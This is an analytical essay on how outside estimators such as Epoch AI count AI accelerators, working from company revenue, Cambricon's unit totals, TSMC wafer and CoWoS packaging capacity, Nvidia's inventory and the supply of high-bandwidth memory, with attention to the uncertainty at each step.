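price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a margin of 60%.

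The table compares the uncertainty at each step of this calculation. The right-hand column shows the ratio of the highest possible chip count to the lowest.

| Link | Range | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Custom accelerators' share of Broadcom's AI revenue | 65–70% | 1.1 times |
| Google's spending in 2025 | $11–13 billion | 1.2 times |
| Cost of making a TPUv7 | $4,600–5,500 | 1.2 times |
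| Broadcom's margin | 50–65% | 1.4 times |
| Which TPU Google bought | $4,100 (v6e) or $12,000 (v7) | 2.9 times |

The choice of chip model has by far the largest effect on the total. Google's $12 billion would have bought 2.9 million chips if it had all been spent on the v6e, a cheaper chip meant for running AI models, but only a million if it had all been spent on the v7. The actual mix was certainly less extreme, because Broadcom was also making the v5p throughout the year and the v7 only entered production in the second half. Epoch AI also believes that TPU production switches quickly from one chip model to the next, which narrows the possibilities, but its knowledge of the mix rests heavily on conversations with experts. Moving a tenth of the $12 billion from the v6e to the v7 would lower the total by about 190,000 chips.

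An error in the assumed mix of chip generations can also affect estimates of computing capacity much more than estimates of chip counts. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about when each TPU generation replaced the last and lowered its range for Broadcom's margin. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by about 5%, while its estimate of their computing capacity rose by 36%.

Most of the evidence on Broadcom's margin comes from Broadcom. In early 2024 Tan said that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's average, then about 75%. During 2025 Broadcom said they earned less than the rest of its business, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. When someone suggested 45 to 50% on a results call in 2026, Tan firmly disagreed. Tan has an obvious reason to want investors to believe in a high margin. A higher margin implies a higher price per chip, so if his figure is too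 high, the TPU count will be too low. At a margin of 50%, the $5,000 chip would sell for $10,000, and the same revenue would pay for a quarter more chips than at 60%.

### Cambricon's annual report

An outsider can check much more of the calculation for Cambricon, because it publishes unit totals. According to its annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告* (2026), Cambricon made 127,673 "smart chips and boards" that year, 409.84% more than in 2024, and sold 117,436, an increase of 201.57%. Cloud products, which are for data centres, brought in 6.48 billion yuan, or 99.7% of revenue. Edge products, small chips for devices outside data centres, brought in 3.39 million yuan, down from about 6.54 million the year before.

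Epoch AI wants to know how many of the pieces sold were Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI accelerator. It works backwards to 2024 and then forwards again:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces made in 2024, all taken to be 590s | 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 | about 25,000 |
| Pieces sold in 2024 | 117,436 ÷ 3.0157 | about 38,900 |
| Edge chips sold in 2024 | 38,900 − 25,000 | about 13,900 |
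| Price of an edge chip | 6.54 million yuan ÷ 13,900 | about 471 yuan |
| Edge chips sold in 2025 | 3.39 million yuan ÷ 471 yuan | about 7,200 |
| 590s sold in 2025 | 117,436 − 7,200 | about 110,000 |

The doubtful step is Epoch AI's subtraction of Cambricon's 2024 production from its 2024 sales to get 13,900 edge chips. Both totals cover the same range of products, but Epoch AI counts all the production as 590s and splits the sales between 590s and edge chips. At face value, the difference only means that Cambricon sold 13,900 more units than it made and took the extra units from stock. Epoch AI's reading is exactly right only if Cambricon made no edge chips in 2024 and sold 13,900 made earlier.

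Sales from stock could plausibly explain the 2024 gap, because Cambricon holds a large inventory. It reports 857,057 pieces in stock at the end of 2025, only 0.63% more than a year earlier. If sales from stock do explain the gap, it had about 865,000 at the end of 2023. A Chinese broker's note, *业绩超预期，存货关键指标预示国产 AI 芯片拐点有望到来* (2025), puts the value of Cambricon's entire inventory at the end of 2023 at only about 100 million yuan, or under 120 yuan a piece. The stock must therefore consist of very cheap chips or of old ones that Cambricon had already written down to almost nothing. The pieces it sold from stock in 2024 were probably cheap too.

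However, some of the 13,900 could have been leftover cards with older cloud chips rather than edge chips. Cambricon (2022) lists four such cloud chips, the Siyuan 100, 270, 290 and 370.

The answer for 2025 hardly depends on this. Edge revenue fell by 48%, so if the price of an edge chip stayed the same, Cambricon sold 52% as many of them as in 2024. Even on the unrealistic assumption that every piece it sold in 2024 was an edge chip, it would have sold only about 20,000 edge chips in 2025, leaving 97,000 other pieces. If it sold no edge chips in either year, the number of other pieces is 117,000. If the edge price had halved between the two years, Epoch AI's estimate of 110,000 would fall only to about 103,000. The other pieces were probably nearly all 590s, since Cambricon's next accelerator, the Siyuan 690, was late. TrendForce relays a rumour that even limited production of the 690 has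 slipped to the second half of 2026.

The 2024 result is much less certain. Cambricon's *2024年年度报告* (2025) gives revenue of 1.17 billion yuan, nearly all of it from cloud products. Dividing the cloud revenue by 25,000 Siyuan 590s gives about 46,600 yuan each, and the same calculation for 2025 gives about 58,800. Epoch AI concludes that the price rose by 26%, and suggests that ByteDance had received a discount as the first big customer. But if a fifth of the pieces made in 2024 were something other than 590s, the price was about the same in both years.

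Cambricon's reported sales to ByteDance favour Epoch AI. Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, supplied 79.1% of Cambricon's 2024 revenue, and the press reported that ByteDance bought about 20,000 of the chips. That comes to roughly 46,500 yuan each, very close to the low price. This is good evidence if the 20,000 figure came from someone who had seen orders, but it adds nothing if they divided the same revenue by a guessed price.

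Cambricon's unit totals can also be used to test the revenue method. In September 2025 the press reported a market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan for the 590. Dividing cloud revenue by those prices gives 81,000 to 108,000 chips, fewer than the 110,000 that the unit totals support, probably because large customers paid less than the market price. Nvidia's largest customers presumably negotiate lower prices too, so counts based on press prices may also be too low for Nvidia.

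Yicai's *Cambricon's Stock Soars to Record High* (2026) reports first-quarter revenue of 2.9 billion yuan. At the same price of 58,800 yuan per chip, that is roughly 49,000 chips. Bloomberg has reported that Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026. To reach that, it would have to sell about 150,000 in each of the remaining quarters, or fewer if its average price has already fallen.

### What true accounts can conceal

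Even accurate accounts can lead to a wrong chip count. When a company starts selling complete servers, it earns more for each chip, so dividing revenue by the old price overstates the number of chips shipped. Cambricon's cloud segment includes servers and whole clusters as well as chips. In 2025 a third of its costs were for "other materials", a category that grew faster than its direct materials. Cambricon's report does not define the category, but if it includes server parts, the 58,800 yuan is partly the price of a server.

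Companies can also report combined revenue for products that an estimator needs to separate, as AMD does with its Instinct accelerators and server processors. The combined segment's revenue was $3.24 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Epoch AI guesses that Instinct brought in 25 to 40% of that, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. If the average Instinct sold for between $10,000 and $20,000, AMD could have shipped 40,000 to 130,000 of them that quarter.

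Revenue also lags behind production, sometimes by a lot. Cambricon's inventory rose from 1.77 billion yuan to 4.94 billion during 2025, mainly because the company bought raw materials. The cloud segment's costs came to about 26,000 yuan for each 590 sold. At that rate, the inventory would be worth as much as the inputs for nearly 190,000 chips. Nobody outside the company knows whether it holds the right parts in the right proportions to build that many, but a forecast based only on revenue would leave out this inventory entirely.

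A company can sell to related parties, such as another company with the same owner, at prices that no outside customer would pay, and a group's combined accounts leave out sales between its own subsidiaries. Cambricon reports no related-party sales among its five largest customers, who provided 89% of its revenue, so such sales are unlikely to distort its figures. Nvidia has a milder form of the problem because its cloud business mostly rents back chips that Nvidia has already sold, so one GPU can bring in revenue twice, first from the sale and then from the cloud customer.

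When a company makes chips for its own use, there may be no sale to count. Amazon designs its Trainium accelerators in a subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, and rents them to customers such as Anthropic. It said in late 2025 that Trainium2 revenue had grown 150% in a quarter, but that revenue was rent, which depends on how many chips customers were using and on what terms. Epoch AI at first estimated the number of chips from Amazon's data centres, then switched to Amazon's own figure when Amazon published one. Google's TPUs would be just as hard to count if Google took over Broadcom's part of the work, because the estimate relies on Broadcom's revenue from TPUs.

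Even Cambricon's unit totals leave a small number of units unaccounted for. The company made 10,237 more units than it sold in 2025, but its stock grew by only about 5,400. It may have used the other 4,900 or so in its own computers, used them for testing or scrapped them.

### Why the method fails for Huawei

Nearly all of these difficulties apply to Huawei. No stock exchange requires it to publish its revenue from Ascend chips. It sells many of them inside its own servers and CloudMatrix systems, at a single price that also covers networking and other components. It also installs Ascends in its own cloud, where customers rent computing capacity, so those chips never have a selling price.

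Huawei also has no supplier like Broadcom that sells it finished chips and reports the revenue. SMIC publishes its results, but its revenue includes wafers made for many customers. Press reports do give totals, such as the $12 billion of AI chip revenue that Tom's Hardware reported for 2026. That would mean 1.2 million chips at an average price of $10,000, or 600,000 at $20,000. Both prices are hypothetical, and Huawei publishes nothing that would help an outsider choose between them.

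This is why Epoch AI falls back on other analysts' volume estimates for Huawei. A more independent estimate has to start from the parts Huawei needs for each Ascend accelerator.

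## Bounding output by wafers and packaging capacity

A factory that has run out of memory cannot finish another accelerator, however many processor dies it has in store. It also has to stop if it runs out of dies or of room on the packaging line. Whichever runs out first is the binding input, and it puts a ceiling on output that does not depend on what anyone says about sales:

maximum output = packaging yield × the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip), (packaging slots) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

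A packaging slot is space for one package. In the invented plant described earlier, the binding input was memory.

Inputs left over from earlier years, such as Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, also count toward the limit. An upper bound requires generous assumptions about supply and yield, because actual output could exceed an estimate based on middling figures. Memory supply needs a separate calculation, but the numbers of dies and packaging slots both come from wafer counts.

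### From wafers to chips

A standard wafer is 300 mm across. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm is unusable, which leaves a circle 294 mm wide with an area of about 67,900 mm². Dividing that area by the area of a die gives too many dies, because rectangles do not fit neatly against a curved edge. A common approximation subtracts the ones lost there:

dies per wafer ≈ (usable area ÷ die area) − (π × usable diameter ÷ √(2 × die area))

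For an 800 mm² die this is 85 − 23, or 62. For a 100 mm² die it is 679 − 65, or 614.

Some of those dies will have defects. If defects land at random and a single one ruins a die, the share of dies that escape follows the Poisson formula:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

The exponent is the average number of defects per die. The earlier comparison of phone dies with 800 mm² dies used the same formula, but the table assumes a lower defect rate of 0.1 per square centimetre. It also assumes one die per chip and a packaging yield of 97%.

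| | Small die | Large die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 100 mm² | 800 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 614 | 62 |
| Average defects per die | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Yield | 90% | 45% |
| Working dies | 556 | 28 |
| Chips after packaging | 539 | 27 |

The large die has eight times the area of the small one, but a wafer produces only a twentieth as many large dies as small ones. If each chip joins two large dies, as Nvidia's B200 does, the wafer would produce 13 or 14 chips.

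An error in the defect rate also matters more for large dies. Halving the rate to 0.05 would raise the number of large chips by 49% and the number of small ones by only 5%. Outsiders rarely know the defect rate, so an estimate of accelerator output from wafers alone has a wide range.

The Poisson formula tends to underestimate the yield of large dies. Defects often cluster, and several defects on one die do no more harm than one. Designers can also salvage some flawed dies by switching off the damaged part. An upper bound on output therefore requires a higher yield than the formula gives.

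### Counting TSMC's wafers

Epoch AI estimates how many wafers TSMC makes with each process from the revenue that process brings in. The leading American accelerators use two process families, which the industry calls 3 nm and 5 nm.

For the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC (2026) reported total revenue of $33.73 billion and said that 3 nm accounted for 28% of wafer revenue. Multiplying the two gives $9.4 billion, but that is too much, because TSMC also earns money from packaging, testing and other work. Epoch AI puts 3 nm wafer revenue at $8.01 billion, which implies that wafers brought in about 85% of the total. It then divides by an estimated price:

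$8.01 billion ÷ $20,000 per wafer ≈ 400,000 wafers

Starting from total revenue instead would have given 472,000 wafers, or 18% too many.

The price is an estimate, as it was for finished chips. Epoch AI's range of $17,000 to $22,000 per wafer gives 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. The same method gives 576,000 wafers for the 5 nm family. Epoch AI then assumes that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for these processes, which brings the world total for the quarter to nearly 1.1 million wafers.

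SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC shipped 385,000 3 nm wafers in the same quarter. For all of 2025, Epoch AI's count is about 8% higher than SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because it used a fixed price, while the average price probably changed as customers and process versions changed.

TSMC's total wafer shipments provide another check, though a loose one. The company shipped 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) gives revenue of $46.72 billion, with 33% of wafer revenue from 3 nm and 28% from 5 nm. If wafers still brought in 85% of revenue and prices had not changed, TSMC shipped about 1.3 million 3 nm and 5 nm wafers. The other 3.2 million would then have sold for a little under $5,000 each on average, which is believable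 because most of them used older, cheaper processes.

These counts describe what TSMC shipped. Last year's 3 nm output doesn't cap this year's, because TSMC can add capacity and shift it between process nodes. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the company was adding three 3 nm factories and converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to 3 nm work. He also described sharing capacity between the 7, 5 and 3 nm families.

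### Counting packaging slots

Epoch AI assumes that CoWoS capacity grew linearly between the year-end figures described earlier, which gives about 650,000 wafers for 2025. The year-end figures are uncertain, and Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* marks the range that Epoch AI uses for the end of 2025 with an "e" for "estimated". If TSMC's expansion ran late, the linear assumption would overstate capacity for much of the year.

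TSMC's accounts offer some support for the estimate of 650,000 CoWoS wafers. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that advanced packaging brought in slightly over 10% of 2025 revenue, which was $122 billion, so packaging revenue was about $12 billion. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS wafer at $12,000 for the older version and $17,000 for the one that Blackwell uses, so 650,000 wafers would have brought in between $8 billion and $11 billion. That leaves some revenue for TSMC's other kinds of advanced packaging. More than a million CoWoS wafers would have brought in over $12 billion even at the lower price.

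The next step is to work out how many packages fit on a wafer. Epoch AI lays out each accelerator's dies and memory stacks, allowing 11 by 11 mm per stack, and estimates the size of the interposer beneath them. Two 800 mm² dies and eight stacks need at least 2,570 mm², and the dies-per-wafer formula gives about 13 packages of that size.

TrendForce reports that TSMC now makes CoWoS packages with 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, and plans to reach 14 times by 2028. If a machine can print about 850 mm² at once, a wafer has room for at most 14 of the current packages and 5 of the planned ones. Each larger package would hold more dies and memory, so computing capacity need not fall. But an estimator who assumed that packages would grow in number as fast as wafers would get far too many chips.

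A ceiling based on TSMC alone can also be too low, because other companies do similar packaging. TrendForce says TSMC has begun to outsource some of its simpler products, and relays a forecast that the packaging firm ASE would more than triple its CoWoS capacity to 20,000–25,000 wafers a month. DIGITIMES forecasts a worldwide capacity of 1.3 million wafers in 2026, of which 28% is "CoWoS-like". If that means packaging by other firms, the world total is almost 40% above TSMC's own. TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) reports that some cloud companies are also considering Intel's rival technology, EMIB. A ceiling based on CoWoS capacity would not include chips packaged that way.

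### Making the inputs and outputs balance

With supply estimated, an estimator can work backwards from chip sales to the wafers and packaging they required, and compare the two. This is a mass balance, and sales alone do not complete it:

inputs used = inputs in chips sold + increase in inputs held as stock + inputs in chips written off

Here "stock" covers unused parts, unfinished chips and finished chips that nobody has bought yet.

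To correct for timing, Epoch AI assigns ten thirteenths of the logic wafers to the quarter before the sale, because the lag described earlier is ten weeks and a quarter has thirteen. If a company sells 1.3 million chips from January to March, the wafers for one million of them are counted in the previous year. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the lag as twelve weeks, which would raise the one million to 1.2 million. Epoch AI assigns two thirds of packaging and memory, which have a shorter lag, to the earlier quarter.

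Wafer and packaging use also has to be defined in the same way as supply. Epoch AI counts a logic wafer when TSMC completes it, because the supply estimate comes from revenue on shipped wafers. It counts packaging from the time a chip enters the line, because the supply estimate measures capacity and a chip takes up space for as long as it stays there.

Stock is harder to convert. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80% of it to GPUs, in line with their share of Nvidia's revenue. It then treats each type of stock differently:

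| Nvidia's inventory | Value | What Epoch AI assumes it had used |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | Memory, for about half the GPU share; no logic wafers or packaging |
| Unfinished chips | $8.8 billion | Logic wafers for all of them; memory and packaging for about 70% |
| Finished chips | $8.8 billion | All three |

The 70% figure comes from the time a chip spends at each stage. Testing and cutting take one to four weeks, while packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight, so most unfinished chips should have reached the packaging line. In a separate, shorter analysis, Epoch AI assumed that half had.

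Correcting for inventory can count the same chips twice. When Epoch AI built its model, AMD had already published its sales for early 2026, which included many chips that had been in production in December. Epoch AI therefore left AMD's unfinished chips out of its inventory correction. Manufacturing partners hold Google's and Amazon's unfinished chips, so an estimate could miss them instead. For Amazon, Epoch AI extended the 2025 trend from 335,000 chips in the fourth quarter to about 390,000 in the first quarter of 2026, and counted part of the first-quarter figure as 2025 production.

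### The H20 write-down

The balance also has to include the H20s that Nvidia wrote off after the US restriction of April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that there were 600,000 to 700,000 of them, which implies a manufacturing cost of about $2,700 to $3,200 per chip. It divides the $1.9 billion write-down by the cost of making an H20 because companies normally value unsold stock at cost. Dividing by the selling price of $10,000 to $13,000 would have given fewer than 200,000.

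Nvidia (2025) announced a charge of $4.5 billion, but this also covered commitments to buy supplies. Treating the whole amount as finished chips would overstate their number, at 1.4 million to 1.7 million. In *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia said that the rule had also prevented it from shipping $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. At selling prices, that is 190,000 to 250,000 chips, a rough minimum for the number stranded.

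*Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (Business Day, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said in July 2025 that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock. Epoch AI's model gives the same range, and Epoch AI treats the match as support for its cost estimates. The match does support them, but less than it appears to, because the press figure had been public for months when Epoch AI released its model and may have influenced the costs it chose.

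Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia finished the stranded H20s between December 2024 and April 2025, which puts their packaging between October and February, when CoWoS capacity was scarcest. An H20 has one large die and six memory stacks, and about 28 packages of that size should fit on a wafer. At that rate, 650,000 chips would have used about 23,000 wafers, or roughly a tenth of TSMC's CoWoS capacity over those two quarters.

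### How full the packaging lines were

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 98% of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Without the written-off H20s, the figure would have been closer to 89%. As TSMC expanded, their share fell to between 83% and 86% in the later quarters, and was about 87% for 2025 as a whole. The four companies used only about 10% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers that year.

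Other Epoch AI publications give slightly different numbers. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the logic share at about 11%, while the shorter analysis gives 12% for logic and over 90% for CoWoS. Much of the difference in the CoWoS share could come from timing. The shorter analysis compares the chips of 2025 with packaging supply from about eight weeks earlier, when supply was lower, so its supply estimate is only 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. Dividing the same use by that smaller supply would raise the CoWoS share from 87% to about 93%.

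Several outside estimates of how much packaging each chip designer used are close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan put AMD's CoWoS use in 2025 at 52,000 wafers, against Epoch AI's 55,000. JP Morgan's figure of 96,000 for Broadcom is higher than Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google's TPUs, but Broadcom also makes chips for other customers. Epoch AI also cites SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares, which nearly match its own. These estimates are less independent, because SemiWiki also supplied the capacity figures in Epoch AI's model.

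If the four companies' combined share came out above 100%, at least one of the numbers behind it would have to be wrong. The chip count might be too high or the estimate of packaging capacity too low, but the excess would not show which. It could also disappear if some production belonged to another quarter or if an outside firm did some of the packaging.

Epoch AI's estimate for the first quarter of 2025 comes close to this situation. Epoch AI runs its model 10,000 times, each time drawing new values from the ranges for prices, yields and capacities. In a meaningful share of the runs, the four designers use more packaging than existed. Because those runs are impossible, an estimator could discard them, which would shift the estimate towards lower chip counts, higher capacity or both. For the whole of 2025, the probability of exceeding CoWoS supply is about zero, partly because errors in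 timing matter less over a year.

A share below 100% proves much less. Epoch AI could not assign 13% of the 2025 CoWoS supply to the four designers. That is about 84,000 wafers, enough for about 1.1 million B200-sized packages. Other designers may have used some of this supply, and some may have gone unused while TSMC was starting up new lines. But Epoch AI may also have missed chips that the four companies made. Their true use could have been up to 15% higher than Epoch AI's estimate without exceeding the estimated supply.

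Logic wafer supply places almost no useful limit on estimates of the four designers' total. Epoch AI estimates that they use 10% of supply, so their actual use could be several times higher without exceeding what TSMC made. Epoch AI thinks Apple probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI designers combined, so setting a tighter limit would require estimating how many wafers Apple and the other customers bought.

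Wafers can be hard to get even when AI chips use a small share of the supply. In January 2026 Wei said that cloud companies had told him "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". They had a reason to say this, because they wanted him to build more capacity, and "silicon" may have included packaging. Epoch AI thinks logic constrained production less than packaging or memory did in 2024 and 2025, because AI chip designers could outbid phone and computer makers for existing wafers. It expects logic to limit production more as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to 3 nm.

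## Estimating how much high-bandwidth memory is made

The formula for maximum output also needs the number of memory stacks, which can't be worked out from TSMC's wafers. Complete accounts from the three main makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, would give a nearly complete count. But because HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, the companies usually include it in their DRAM revenue.

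Changing prices make it hard to infer production from that revenue. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that the Chinese memory maker CXMT shipped 11% more memory in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, at prices 57% higher. This implies that its revenue rose by about 74%, mostly because of higher prices.

HBM makers can also use the same wafers for ordinary memory, and Wang and colleagues estimate that this yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), HBM was selling at close to the same price as conventional DRAM. If that means the price per gigabyte, a wafer of ordinary memory brought in about three times as much money as a wafer of HBM. Supply contracts and specialized stacking equipment limit how quickly a company can switch, but its total DRAM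 capacity is still a poor guide to how much HBM it makes.

### From one supplier's revenue to the world total

Epoch AI starts from whichever supplier has said most about a given quarter:

world HBM revenue = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ its share of the HBM market

Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for its quarter from June to August 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives Micron 21% of the market in the third quarter, so worldwide HBM revenue was about $9.5 billion. Micron's quarter ended a month before the calendar quarter, which makes this estimate about 6% too low in a market growing by 20% a quarter.

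Epoch AI calculates SK Hynix's HBM revenue by multiplying the company's DRAM revenue by HBM's share of it. SK Hynix said that share was about 30% in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth.

The resulting quarterly estimates, in billions of dollars, can be compared with annual totals that Micron gave to investors:

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Sum | Micron's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
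| 2024 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 18.4 | about 18 |
| 2025 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 35.1 | about 35 |

The quarterly estimates add up to within 3% of Micron's annual totals, but this is weaker support for them than it seems, because Epoch AI checked them against those same totals. It chose the estimate it found most informative for each quarter, and it probably would not have kept a set that missed the totals badly. Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its figure for any single quarter.

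A rough calculation from SK Hynix's revenue gives a similar answer for 2025. Wang and colleagues put the company's DRAM revenue that year at $52.1 billion. If HBM stayed at 40% of that, SK Hynix earned $20.8 billion from HBM. Its share of the HBM market averaged 59% over the last three quarters, which implies a world total of $35 billion. However, the 40% figure is from a year earlier, and the sharp rise in ordinary DRAM prices in late 2025 would have lowered HBM's share of the company's DRAM revenue.

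A figure for HBM's share of a company's DRAM revenue can go out of date quickly. Suppose a company earns $6 billion from ordinary DRAM and $4 billion from HBM, and the price of ordinary DRAM then triples. Its DRAM revenue rises to $22 billion and HBM's share falls from 40% to 18%, although the company makes exactly as much HBM as before. An estimator who still used 40% would put HBM revenue at $8.8 billion instead of $4 billion. Something like this happened in 2026. Counterpoint Research found that the whole DRAM market grew by 385% in the year to the second quarter, and ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026) relays Counterpoint's finding that HBM prices fell over the same period.

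### How a wrong market share carries through

An error of one percentage point in a supplier's share changes the estimated world total more when the supplier is small. If Micron's share was 20% rather than 21%, the estimate rises by 5%, whereas a one-point error in SK Hynix's 56% share changes it by less than 2%.

Counterpoint Research's own figures have changed by more than that. For the second quarter of 2025, GMT8 Press' *In the second quarter, Samsung Electronics' global HBM market share dropped* (2025) reported shares of 62% for SK Hynix, 21% for Micron and 17% for Samsung. Counterpoint's later table lists 64%, 21% and 15%. With the revised shares, an estimate of the world total based on Samsung's revenue would rise by 13%, one based on SK Hynix's would fall by 3%, and one based on Micron's would not change. Shares also change with the products. Samsung's reached 33% a year later, so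 dividing its 2026 revenue by the 15% share from 2025 would give more than double the correct world total.

Dividing a company's HBM revenue by its market share to estimate total revenue is also partly circular. To publish a share, Counterpoint Research must already have estimated every supplier's HBM revenue and added up the results. The division mostly recovers that total, which is only as accurate as Counterpoint's estimates for the suppliers that disclose least.

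The annual totals come from Micron, which sells HBM and gains if investors believe the market is large and growing. However, overstating the market would also make Micron's share of it look smaller. Epoch AI cites Goldman Sachs's estimate of $36 billion for 2025 as corroboration, but the bank may have based its estimate on what the suppliers told it.

Suppliers also gain by describing HBM as scarce, since buyers who fear a shortage accept higher prices and sign longer contracts. SK Hynix said on a 2026 results call that "demand is indeed overwhelming supply" (Tom's Hardware, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, 2026). This is probably true, since the company also discussed making shorter stacks to get more of them from the same capacity. But it doesn't show how much HBM is made, because demand can exceed supply at any level of output, and worried customers may order more than they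 need.

### What the American designers leave over

To find out who uses the memory, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips of each type by the gigabytes of HBM on each and by a price per gigabyte, then adds the memory that packaging failures destroy. By this estimate, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 66% of the world's HBM by value in 2024, 90% in 2025, and 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

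Nvidia accounts for most of the change. Its HBM use rose from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion while the market only doubled. Nvidia's use grew faster partly because its newer chips have more memory, with 288 gigabytes in a B300 compared with 80 in an H100.

Both sides of the comparison are in dollars, so the price per gigabyte matters. If an estimator assumes $12 and the true price is $15, the chips' share of the market is a quarter larger than estimated.

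The remainder matters to anyone interested in China, and it is much less certain than the 90%. It was about $3.5 billion in 2025, but it would double to $7 billion if the world market was really a tenth larger than $35 billion, and would be zero if the market was a tenth smaller. TrendForce's estimates for the four designers add up to 95%, which leaves only half as much for everyone else, even though each estimate is within three percentage points of Epoch AI's.

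The remainder seems to contain some information. It rose to 36% of supply in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese firms were stockpiling HBM ahead of US controls, and fell to 15% in the next quarter. Random error would be unlikely to produce a rise and fall that matched the stockpiling so closely. Epoch AI still warns that the remainder can include unused stock, customers it does not track and its own mistakes. It gives a 5% chance that its estimate of the four designers' use in 2025 exceeds the suppliers' total production.

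### From a wafer to a stack

CXMT is too small a part of the HBM market to appear in the shares above, so an estimate of its output has to start from its wafers:

working stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × stacking yield ÷ dies per stack

Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's dies for HBM3, a generation that its foreign rivals have already moved past, pass their tests, and that 70% of the stacks built from them work. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of about 25%. If each die fills the 11 by 11 mm that Epoch AI allows for a stack, one wafer gives:

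| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafer | dies-per-wafer formula, 121 mm² each | about 500 |
| Working dies | 500 × 35% | 175 |
| Stacks attempted | 175 ÷ 8 | about 22 |
| Working stacks | 22 × 70% | about 15 |
| Usable memory | 15 × 24 gigabytes | about 370 gigabytes |

This leaves out the base die at the bottom of each stack and assumes that every memory die holds 3 gigabytes. The eight-high stacks that Samsung sold to China held 16 gigabytes, or 2 gigabytes per die. If CXMT's stacks are the same, the figure in the last row falls by a third.

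CXMT has to test the dies before stacking them. If only 35% of dies are good, a stack of eight untested dies would have no bad ones only about once in 4,400 attempts (0.35⁸). Taller stacks are harder to make even with tested dies. If every layer carries the same risk, a stacking yield of 70% over eight layers means about 95.6% per layer, which would give a yield of only 59% for twelve-high stacks.

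A recent press report gives similar yields. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, from October 2026, cites two unnamed people who put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. Both were describing HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, which would be expected to have a lower yield. One of them said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. A Turkish report, DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, gives 25 to 30% for eight-high HBM3, but it may be repeating an earlier estimate. Raising the overall yield from 20 to 30% increases the count from 12 or 13 stacks per wafer to about 19, but the number of wafers is much less certain.

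### A year-end rate is not a year's output

According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, out of roughly 265,000 wafers in total, and will be starting nearly 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Multiplying the year-end rate by twelve would overstate the year's production, as it would for TSMC's packaging capacity. Epoch AI also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip that uses it, so chips finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, before most of the increase.

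The table shows how much this matters. It assumes 15.3 working stacks per wafer and four stacks per chip (as in Huawei's Ascend 950DT), and ignores packaging losses.

| Reading of the 30,000 | Wafers behind 2026's chips | Working stacks | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate for the whole year | 360,000 | 5.5 million | 1.4 million |
| A steady rise from 5,000 | 210,000 | 3.2 million | 800,000 |
| A steady rise and a five-month lag | 86,000–111,000 | 1.3–1.7 million | 330,000–425,000 |

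The lower number in the bottom row is the result if CXMT started no HBM wafers in the last five months of 2025, and the higher number is the result if it started 5,000 a month. The two corrections reduce the naive figure to 24 to 31% of its original value. Epoch AI reports that in its own model, the same corrections cut the estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM to a quarter.

The same corrections make the following year look better for CXMT. If it reaches 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, as Wang and colleagues expect, about 385,000 wafers would go into that year's chips, roughly four times as many as in 2026. Comparing only the year-end rates would suggest that output less than doubles.

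Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all the HBM made by XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan. It estimates XMC's output at a tenth of CXMT's. With these shares and an 80% packaging yield, the bottom row becomes 225,000 to 290,000 chips, a range that includes Epoch AI's own median of 240,000. This agreement shows that the arithmetic works, but it isn't independent evidence, because both calculations use the same wafer figures.

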